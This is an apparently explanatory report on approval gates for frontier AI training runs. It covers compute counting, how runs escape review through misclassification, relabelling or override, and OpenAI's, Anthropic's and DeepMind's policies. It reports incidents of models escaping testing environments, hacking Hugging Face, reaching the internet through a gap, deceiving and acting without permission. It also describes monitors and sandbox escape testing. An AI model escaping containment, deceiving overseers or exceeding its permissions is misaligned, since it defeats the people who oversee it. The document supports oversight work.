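# Review and approval gates for frontier AI training runs and how they can be circumvented

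## Training runs, reviews and the parts of an approval gate

An approval gate is a point in a project where work must stop until a named person or body approves it. Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical plants have long used gates. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, have recently begun to require them before their largest training runs. A training run is one continuous use of computing power to create or change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input.

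Approval before training matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. During training, it often has access to tools, code execution and a network. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The pause came after OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and after early signs that the company's next model might reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

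When a rule requires review for only some categories of training run, a run in any other category can miss the approval gate without anyone breaking the rule. The categories mostly follow the stages of training, so understanding how this happens requires knowing what kinds of run each stage involves.

### How a model comes about

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes in unusual detail how the team built six language models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters (here, another word for weights) and was trained in stages, each starting from the checkpoint the previous stage produced. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Anyone who has the file can resume the same training from it or begin quite different training.

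Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The K2 Team's model started with no knowledge and learned to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. In the next stage, mid-training, the team continued this training on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens and increased the length of text the model could handle at once.

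In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a checking program scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The team trained five RL specialists from the same checkpoint, for search, tool use and other domains, and merged their weights into one model. It then used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked demonstrations. RL and fine-tuning together took 13.3 days. For its smallest model, the team replaced fine-tuning with distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

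The release lists 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints for the six models, but another developer could count the same work differently. Merging the five specialists took a few minutes and would hardly count under a rule based on computing power, although it changed every part of the model that the specialists had changed. To know what a run amounts to, a reviewer therefore needs its run lineage, the record of which earlier models, checkpoints and data it builds on.

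The names of the stages are also not clearly defined. The K2 Team included transcripts of agents at work in its mid-training data, while other developers might keep them for a later stage. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes RL on texts normally used for pretraining. "Pretraining" can thus mean a position in the sequence, a kind of data or a method, and a run can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others.

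Developers do a lot of small work around their large runs. The K2 Team, for example, settled its main choices in small experiments before pretraining because pretraining is so expensive. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes how an artificial training corpus was made, reports that the final production took 6,144.6 of 16,044 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour) and exploratory development took the rest. Most such experiments are discarded, and a developer who sent each one to a review board would get little done. It is therefore hard to avoid exempting some small work from full review.

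Size is still an uncertain guide. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that RL methods that look better on small budgets can do worse on large ones, so a reassuring small experiment may not predict the large run. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run during its 2026 pause but continued smaller training, partly to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. This approach was reasonable, but it depended heavily on where the company drew the line between large and small.

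### Counting the computing

The usual measure of size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is a trigger set as a number of these operations, and some laws now contain one. For pretraining there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of 6. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, because the model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion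 training tokens, for which the formula yields about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

An honest person can still go badly wrong with the formula. K2-Horizon's largest model is a "mixture of experts", which means that each token passes through only part of the network, about 23.6 billion of its 376 billion parameters. The formula gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining with the smaller parameter count and about 3.4 × 10²⁵, sixteen times as much, with the larger. The smaller count is the right one for estimating the operations actually performed. The European Commission offers the formula only for "some dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, and a hurried reader could overlook the restriction.

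The estimate suits pretraining because the developer fixes N and D in advance and each token goes through one forward and one backward pass. In RL, the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the cost for one common method. Generating a token takes 2N operations and learning from it takes 6N, for a total of 8N. Many set-ups also run each token through a frozen reference copy of the model, which adds another 2N. Counting only 6N per token would miss a quarter of the operations without the reference copy and two-fifths with it. The number of tokens is also hard to know in advance because it depends on the length of the model's answers.

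In the second RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), writing the answers took 81% of the clock time of a typical training step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. Shen and colleagues count writing as only 20 to 25% of the operations. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide. The same RL run could therefore fall into different categories under a limit in GPU-hours and a limit in FLOP.

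It is also harder to predict the results of RL from compute than those of pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as pretraining compute grows, over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a reviewer can use an estimate of compute to predict something about the model. RL has no comparably settled rule, although *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* proposes a recipe with more predictable results. The paper also reports that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so runs that use relatively little compute can evidently change a model's behaviour a great deal. RL's share of compute may also grow. In the chess-playing models of Shen and colleagues, the best share to give RL rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for one model size. Those models are tiny, and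 it is not known whether the pattern holds at the frontier.

### Six parts

Approval gates differ a good deal between companies and industries, but one can take most of them apart into the same six pieces.

| Part | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rule decides whether a run or change must go through the gate | The rule measures something, such as size, that a dangerous run may lack |
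| Classification | Somebody places the run in a category that fixes how much review it gets | The category does not match the work |
| Evidence | The team hands over test results and arguments about the risk | The tests concern an earlier checkpoint, or leave out the awkward findings |
| Decision-maker | A named person or body approves, refuses or sets conditions | The person who decides also answers for the schedule |
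| Enforcement | A technical or organisational barrier stops work without approval | The computing cluster accepts the job anyway |
| Record | A file preserves what the team proposed and who decided what | Nobody can later reconstruct what ran, or why |

The trigger and the classification are easy to confuse. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier RL run. That is a fairly broad trigger. Somebody still has to decide whether a particular job is RL and whether its model counts as frontier, and that decision is the classification. Even an excellent trigger can lose most of its value if jobs are misclassified.

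### Why the label is the weak part

A reviewer can catch a mistake in the evidence, but a mistake in the classification may go unnoticed because the classification determines whether anyone reviews the run. Once a run is labeled "no review needed", no one assembles evidence or asks the decision-maker for approval, and the cluster correctly allows the job to run as exempt. This can happen even when the other five parts of the gate work perfectly.

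The team that wants to do a run usually writes its label. This makes sense because the team knows the work best, but it also has a cluster reserved and a deadline, and it loses days to a review. Public regulation has much the same arrangement, in that the developer supplies the inputs to a compute estimate even though it has the most to gain from a low number. *EngGPT2* (2026) estimates the training compute of its own openly released model to classify it under EU rules. The estimate is based on hours of processor time and assumes that the processors ran at 21% of their peak speed in pretraining and 8% in mid-training. Nothing suggests that these figures are wrong. The European Commission lets providers choose their method if they document their assumptions and if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%.

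The label is also easy to change. New evidence requires new experiments, and a new trigger requires somebody to amend a policy, probably in front of colleagues, but changing the category takes only a few words on a form. The names for stages of AI training are so loose that people can often find a defensible term that fits the lighter category.

Exempt work can leave records even when published compute figures omit it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives GPU-hours for the released model's lineage but leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. The CantoneseLLM developers included their failed attempts, which raised the RL total from 1,697 to 2,472 GPU-hours. *It's All Training* collected every job connected with the project from the cluster's scheduling software. A scheduling log shows how long certain processors were busy, but it seldom shows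 what the team hoped to learn or why anyone thought the run harmless, which a review file would contain. None of these developers was hiding anything. They were accounting for a finished product, as most people do, and such accounts tend to leave out side work.

### Error, relabelling and override

Three quite different things can explain why a run starts without the review it should have had. Suppose a team takes a model that has passed review and continues training it by RL on a new set of tasks.

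The team may misclassify the run by honest mistake. For example, the form offers "new model" and "fine-tuning", the engineer thinks of the work as fine-tuning, and nobody has written down that RL on new tasks belongs in a different category. Better definitions, a second reader and a rule that doubtful cases go to the stricter category all help. Punishment does harm here because it teaches people to keep quiet about mistakes they find later.

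A team may also deliberately relabel a run, describing it so that it falls in the lighter category when the team knows it belongs in the stricter one. Clearer definitions do little to prevent this and may even show the team where the boundary lies. Remedies have to either give the labelling to people who don't benefit from the result, or check the label against records the team doesn't write, such as the cluster's own data on what ran.

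In an open override, finally, everyone agrees on the run's category, but a senior person orders it to start even though the reviewers have refused or have not finished. This may be the worst decision of the three, but it is also the easiest to find. Checking labels won't prevent it, because the label is correct. The important questions are who can override the reviewers, whether that person must sign and give reasons, and who learns of it afterwards.

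Careless misclassification and deliberate relabelling look the same on paper, because the form is marked "fine-tuning" in either case. They differ in what people knew when they filled it in. An auditor can learn something from the direction of the mistakes, since carelessness alone should sometimes put harmless runs in the strict category, whereas relabelling always moves work towards less review. The test is imperfect because people under time pressure also sincerely misread rules in their own favour, and such misreadings probably account for a large part of the problem.

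### Safety cases, waivers and management of change

AI developers have started to borrow older industries' names for several of these arrangements. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and the decision-maker receives both the case and the review. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument is convincing. The paper mainly covers safety cases for releasing a model, but it mentions the start of a training run as another possible use.

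Critics fear that a weak safety case gives false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

For training runs, the scope matters most because it determines when an old approval lapses. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow a margin for later improvements, including those from further training with more than 10% of the pretraining compute, and require a new safety case once the model has used up that margin. By compute alone, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL, at 3.75%, would have fallen within the margin.

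A waiver is a recorded decision to go ahead even though the work does not meet a requirement. It names who accepted which shortfall, ideally for a limited time, so that others can inspect the override. Management of change is the procedure hazardous industries use to review alterations to plant, process or design. It acts as a gate for changes to something already approved, and it requires a description of the approved version to compare the change against. That version is harder to define in AI training because every stage alters the weights that the previous review examined.

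## What AI developers now require before a large training run

AI developers' earliest safety policies tied checks to the growth of a model rather than to the start of a run. OpenAI's 2023 rule, as summarised in the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, called for tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time "effective training compute" doubled. Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for better methods. If a new technique reaches the same result with half the operations, a run that uses it counts as twice its raw size. A successor with ten times the effective compute of the last tested model would pass three doublings and need at least three rounds of tests. In each round, OpenAI would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous capabilities, then test it with and without its safety measures.

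Anthropic had a similar rule in 2023 with a longer interval between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's shorter interval because in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, can emerge fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Some other ability might therefore change the risk over a threefold increase or less, between two tests. The argument is fair, but even a rule that requires a test at every doubling misses a lot. RL that adds a few per cent to a model's compute, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, falls far short of a doubling unless the developer also counts the RL as a better training method and estimates its effect.

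The research organisation METR, which evaluates AI models, compared three early policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The developers typically planned to evaluate their models during training and before and after release, and they set conditions for halting development if their safety measures proved insufficient. They also intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

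By April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tied safeguards during development to a model's capabilities. OpenAI may not release a model with a "High" capability to users until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must have sufficient safeguards during development as well, "irrespective of deployment plans", so a team cannot avoid the requirement by promising to keep the model in the laboratory.

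Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The company's leaders could therefore overrule their safety advisers without breaking the framework's rules, although the board committee should learn of it.

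A capability trigger cannot apply before training starts, because the developer has no model to test yet. It takes effect partway through development, and by then the model may already be capable enough to need the safeguards.

### Which runs OpenAI paused in August 2026

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported that evaluations over the previous few days had found significant advances in coding and cybersecurity in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and it treated this doubt as enough reason to act. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

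Press accounts made the rating sound firmer than it was. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, and that the company's framework committed it to pausing development at that point. The framework actually requires sufficient safeguards during development, and only work that lacks them has to pause. Fortune also described the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

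OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes several measures with different scopes. The pause is not a general halt to training, though it is easily mistaken for one.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Paused it immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, then cleared workloads one by one |
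| RL training on the latest models intended for deployment | Paused it for two weeks |
| The largest planned frontier RL run | Still had it on hold on 18 August |
| Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Continued them, partly to test the safeguards |
| Astra training and evaluations that missed the new security standard | Kept many of them paused until it could move them to upgraded environments |

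The two-week pause applied only to RL training on OpenAI's latest models that were intended for deployment. The announcement does not mention a pause in pretraining or specify whether RL continued on models meant only for research. Nobody has suggested that a team used these conditions to keep a run going, but a company can decide to deploy a model after training it for research. In this respect the pause was narrower than the Critical rule of 2025, which applies regardless of how the company plans to use the model.

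OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. The rule's scope is relatively clear, because an engineer can tell from technical records whether a job gives the model tools, whatever the job's purpose. Capability is harder to determine, but naming an existing model at least gives people something to compare with.

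OpenAI's earlier monitoring shows why it matters which activities oversight covers. The company had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered riskiest because they can combine capable models with tools and access to sensitive systems. It had not monitored every training run or other use of a model with tools. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI's models later broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face. Testing had probably fallen into a category with lighter oversight, although OpenAI did not say so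 in its August post.

In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in the system. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

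This is a kind of gate in the middle of a run, where the people who want to continue have to show that continuing is safe. That is a sensible default when an agent can do a great deal in half an hour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computing a model needs to generate its outputs). A shortage of compute, like a deadline, therefore gives a team a reason to prefer a category without monitoring.

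### The September guidelines

Despite the August measures, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September, after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model that had shown more deception than its predecessor and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission.

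On 28 September, OpenAI published its proposal for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run starts or continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. It doubted that safety cases for AI could easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

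IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, the reviewers of the safety case would include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each reviewer should have the power to veto the run. The head of safety could then stop a run even if everyone else wanted it, whereas under the 2025 arrangement leadership could reject the advisory group's recommendation. The research lead's veto probably adds less, because that person is usually responsible for getting the run done.

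thezvi would extend the vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff so that the power does not sit at one level of management. He also lists dissents among the headings of the guidelines and links them with pre-mortems, exercises in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. A file that preserves such objections is valuable after an accident. It may do some good beforehand too, since a manager who approves a run over a written objection knows that others can later read it.

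The senior leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants these duties to count in the leaders' performance reviews, so that training teams themselves push safety work forward. This would help, because a leader judged only on finishing a model has little reason to welcome a delay. But if reviews count incidents without considering how honestly people reported them, people have a reason to play incidents down.

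Several of the guidelines would work without anybody's approval. For example, if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit, the affected run should pause automatically. The August procedure relied on teams to pause the work themselves, so a run could continue while the person on call was asleep. The automatic pause is only a partial remedy, because somebody can acknowledge an alert and then misjudge it.

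According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company also recommends keeping transcripts of agents' activity in tamper-resistant storage, such as write-once storage, where a user can add a file but cannot change it later. This is meant to make incident investigations reliable and prevent accidental edits. An auditor could also use the transcripts to check how a team classified a run without asking the team. For example, if a run was classified as having no tools but its transcript contains tool calls, the classification is wrong.

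Another recommendation is that a developer should be able to identify every downstream use of a model found to be misaligned, such as generating training data or scoring other models' answers, and remove the effects if necessary. This requires a broader record of run lineage than a list of checkpoints, because a new model may have learned from the faulty model's outputs without containing any of its weights.

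The technical guidelines tell reviewers what evidence to expect in the file. The Indian Express describes the following:

- Developers should check training data and environments with AI agents and by hand, and should adjust graders, the programs that score a model's work, to penalise attempts to exploit the tests.
- They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress.
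- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade those who monitor it.
- They should let checkpoints from frontier runs attack the company's own sandboxes, the closed environments that contain a model, in order to find gaps. These attacks need a safety analysis first.

The sandbox attacks require a safety analysis first, even though they are themselves safety research. Asking a highly capable model to break out of its container is dangerous, and a rule that exempted all safety research from review would let through some of a developer's riskiest work. OpenAI followed a similar principle in August, when it gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the secure environments but still required it to move.

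OpenAI's guidelines cover RL but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express points out. They do not address pretraining either. Starting with RL is reasonable because models act and use tools during it, but a developer who moves agent transcripts into mid-training shifts some of the same learning to a stage the guidelines do not cover.

thezvi considered the list, if OpenAI fully implemented it, "miles ahead of where we are today". He doubted that doing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he wanted the company to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard prevented it. His last point bears on approvals as well. Reviewers who see only successful escapes will think a model safer than it is, especially if the containment is good.

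### A review between stages

By October, OpenAI was describing how frontier training could resume. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, sets out offline environments for training and evaluation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, and it lists findings about escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. These findings are a good reason to test a barrier before a large run depends on it.

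OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the fullest account of the resulting system. It divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, OpenAI releases it to people and organisations outside the company. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

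These reviews control access to a trained model more than they control training. Pretraining, RL and fine-tuning all happen in the research stage, so a team can finish many runs before the first of these reviews. Any gate on individual runs within that stage has to come from the safety-case process. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

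The company had already used one gate of this kind for Astra. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes a mandatory alignment evaluation before "broader internal deployment". The word "broader" implies that some employees could use the model before the evaluation, which may be unavoidable, since people have to use a model to test it. But somebody has to decide when a group of testers is large enough to count as a deployment.

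The November account is less definite about who approves. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations and the board committee may oversee them, so some decisions could go unexamined by either body. Such discretion is hard to avoid when there are many decisions, but it adds another classification step, in which someone decides which ones to send up for review.

One protection in the account does not depend on a reviewer. OpenAI now believes that responsible frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has restructured its research systems to cut off whole clusters. Even a mislabeled run in such a cluster has no connection. Isolation therefore limits the harm from a mistaken classification, but it does not show whether the run was wise, and the October findings suggest that very capable models will keep looking for gaps.

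### Anthropic's delay before pretraining

Anthropic's most visible gate comes earlier, before pretraining. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training the next generation. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the decision.

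The work Anthropic wants to finish gives some idea of the standard. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, partly to prevent theft of the weights. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei thought representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. It is also assessing the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. Monitorability is how reliably people or programs can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

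That assessment could catch changes that a compute threshold would miss, because a new training method can make a model harder to monitor without using more computing power. But it depends on what counts as "significant". Researchers constantly make small improvements to their methods, and several of these can together have a large effect.

Amodei will extend Anthropic's delay if the company's safety and security work has not come far enough by January, according to the essay quoted in Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Smaller research projects are continuing, as they did during OpenAI's August pause. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one model during testing. It plans to try waiting 14 days before using new models that advance its capabilities to help develop more powerful successors.

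The two companies' choices of stage have different advantages. Before pretraining, a developer has not yet spent the computing budget, there are no new weights to steal, and there is still time to secure the cluster that every later stage will use. But the reviewers have no model to examine and must rely on earlier models and forecasts. Before RL, they can test a checkpoint, although by then the company has paid for it and will be reluctant to leave it unused. A developer would probably benefit from having both gates.

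Six weeks is also a long delay in an industry where, by Amodei's estimate as reported by Mathur, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Companies find it harder to maintain a voluntary gate as competitors catch up, and Anthropic has already loosened its written policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that the company had previously agreed to pause development on the basis of capability discoveries but "dialed back that language" in February 2026. The November delay was therefore stricter than the trend in the policy would suggest, but the company's leadership chose it and can also end it.

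Google DeepMind's 2025 text has a different trigger, an "alert threshold". When a model reaches one, corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. They approve the company's response to a capability it has already found, not the training run that may produce it.

### Which requirements are in force

The table compares the main arrangements. A dash means that the accounts of the rule discussed above name nobody for the role.

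| Developer and rule | Trigger | Who classifies | Who approves | What falls outside | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical rule (2025) | A model in development reaches Critical capability | The Safety Advisory Group evaluates models | Leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Development of models below Critical | The framework and the announcement about Astra |
| OpenAI, RL guidelines (September 2026) | A frontier RL run is due to continue | – | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Pretraining and deployment | The guidelines |
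| OpenAI, stage reviews (November 2026) | A model is due to move to internal or external deployment | – | The company, sometimes with the Safety Advisory Group | Individual runs within the research stage | A general description |
| Anthropic, standards for its next model (November 2026) | Pretraining of the next frontier model | – | – | Smaller research projects | Amodei's essay |
| Google DeepMind, response plans (2025) | A model reaches an alert threshold | – | Corporate councils | Models below the threshold | The rule on approval |

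The gaps in the "who classifies" column are more worrying than any single entry. OpenAI has made progress by naming the people who should be able to refuse a frontier RL run, but their vetoes still depend on how the run is classified.

OpenAI says it now requires monitoring for RL with tools at Sol's level or above, the strictest security for Astra, and the review between stages. On safety cases, OpenAI wrote in September that documentation "should be required", and IT之家 reported that the company had begun to put the guidelines into practice. In November, OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Its teams therefore probably write some form of safety case now. It is less certain whether each senior leader has received a veto or whether performance reviews have changed. Full safety cases with the rigour of aviation remain an aspiration.

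Anthropic has also postponed the training, but the general duty to assess risks before training is a proposal Amodei wants made law. Under his proposal, as Mathur summarises it, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block training when they judged the risk unacceptable.

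Nearly everything known about these gates comes from the companies that run them. Outsiders can see that a release has been delayed, but they have to rely on the company to explain why and to describe what happened inside the cluster in the meantime. The employees' warnings before the Hugging Face attack are a reason for caution, since they concern what executives did when safety checks conflicted with a release date. According to DT Next, an OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously and recognised "a need to move faster". The exchange took place before the 2026 reforms, so it isn't evidence of whether they work.

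A dispute at OpenAI in October makes internal review harder to judge. The company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety-cases programme. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and left them unsure of the rules. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The public evidence does not settle why they were dismissed. But a system that relies on recorded dissent needs people who feel safe dissenting, and a dismissal can frighten them even when the employer had proper grounds. OpenAI has since engaged outside assessors, whose work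 it describes as "complementing our safety cases", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The companies' legal documents add little about training runs. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and EU rules, and the framework's risk processes apply to covered models that the company has deployed externally. They cover internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models that circumvent oversight. A model still in training usually hasn't been deployed in either way, so these processes usually don't cover it. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress for mandatory national requirements based on capability.

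OpenAI has since proposed that developers also agree on shared limits. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before moving its systems past the next capability threshold. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

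## Compute thresholds and runs counted in pieces

Developers' own policies use words such as "frontier", which each developer largely interprets for itself. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union instead set thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model. A number is less open to dispute than a word, but somebody still has to decide which operations to add together. A developer who counts each stage of training separately can get a much lower figure than one who adds the stages up. Splitting means dividing one piece of work into parts that each stay below the threshold. It can be deliberate, or it can happen simply because training already proceeds in stages.

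None of these laws requires an official to approve a training run. They impose duties on model developers, mainly to assess risks and report on them. The counting rules still matter for approval gates because a company can use them to decide which runs to review internally. The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators follows the legal compute thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

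### What the laws count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The total must include "computing for the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

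The bill's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started to train a model and "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company can come under the law on the first day of a large run. This is sensible, since a rule that applied only after a run passed the threshold would take effect when most of the work was over. But it makes the developer's plan important, and plans for later fine-tuning are often vague.

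Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. These developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer could do all of this without holding any review before training.

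New York's law has almost the same definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and likewise counts compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and notes that later training could push a model over the threshold even if its pretraining stayed below it.

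The New York act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. This requirement resembles an approval gate, but the statement identifies only the company, its owners and its contacts. The state's new AI office would receive no evidence about the run and no safety case to judge.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds that figure (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). Under Recital 111, part of the act's explanatory preamble, this total covers all the computing a developer uses to make a model more capable before deploying it, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic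 data. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning probably counts, though they find it unclear whether every small amount does.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it. According to the act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold has high-impact capabilities, which gives it some defence against runs that stay just under the threshold.

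Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only when the modification uses "more than one-third of the original model's training compute", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The company often won't know how much compute the original model used. If it can't estimate the amount either, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

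### One model, three runs

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens. This takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND estimate. The company then uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for RL and, some months later, another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning.

| Run | FLOP in this run | Above 10²⁶ if each run counts alone? | Running total | Above 10²⁶ if runs add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁵ | No | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |
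| RL | 3 × 10²⁵ | No | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Further fine-tune | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

If each run counts separately, the model never crosses the threshold, no matter how many more times the company fine-tunes it. Under the cumulative rule in California and New York, it crosses halfway through the last run. That run is the smallest of the three, and an engineer who saw only that job would be unlikely to recognize it as frontier training. A gate at the start of the run therefore has to count both the compute planned for the job and the compute already used in the earlier runs that produced the model. A cluster could in principle add these up automatically.

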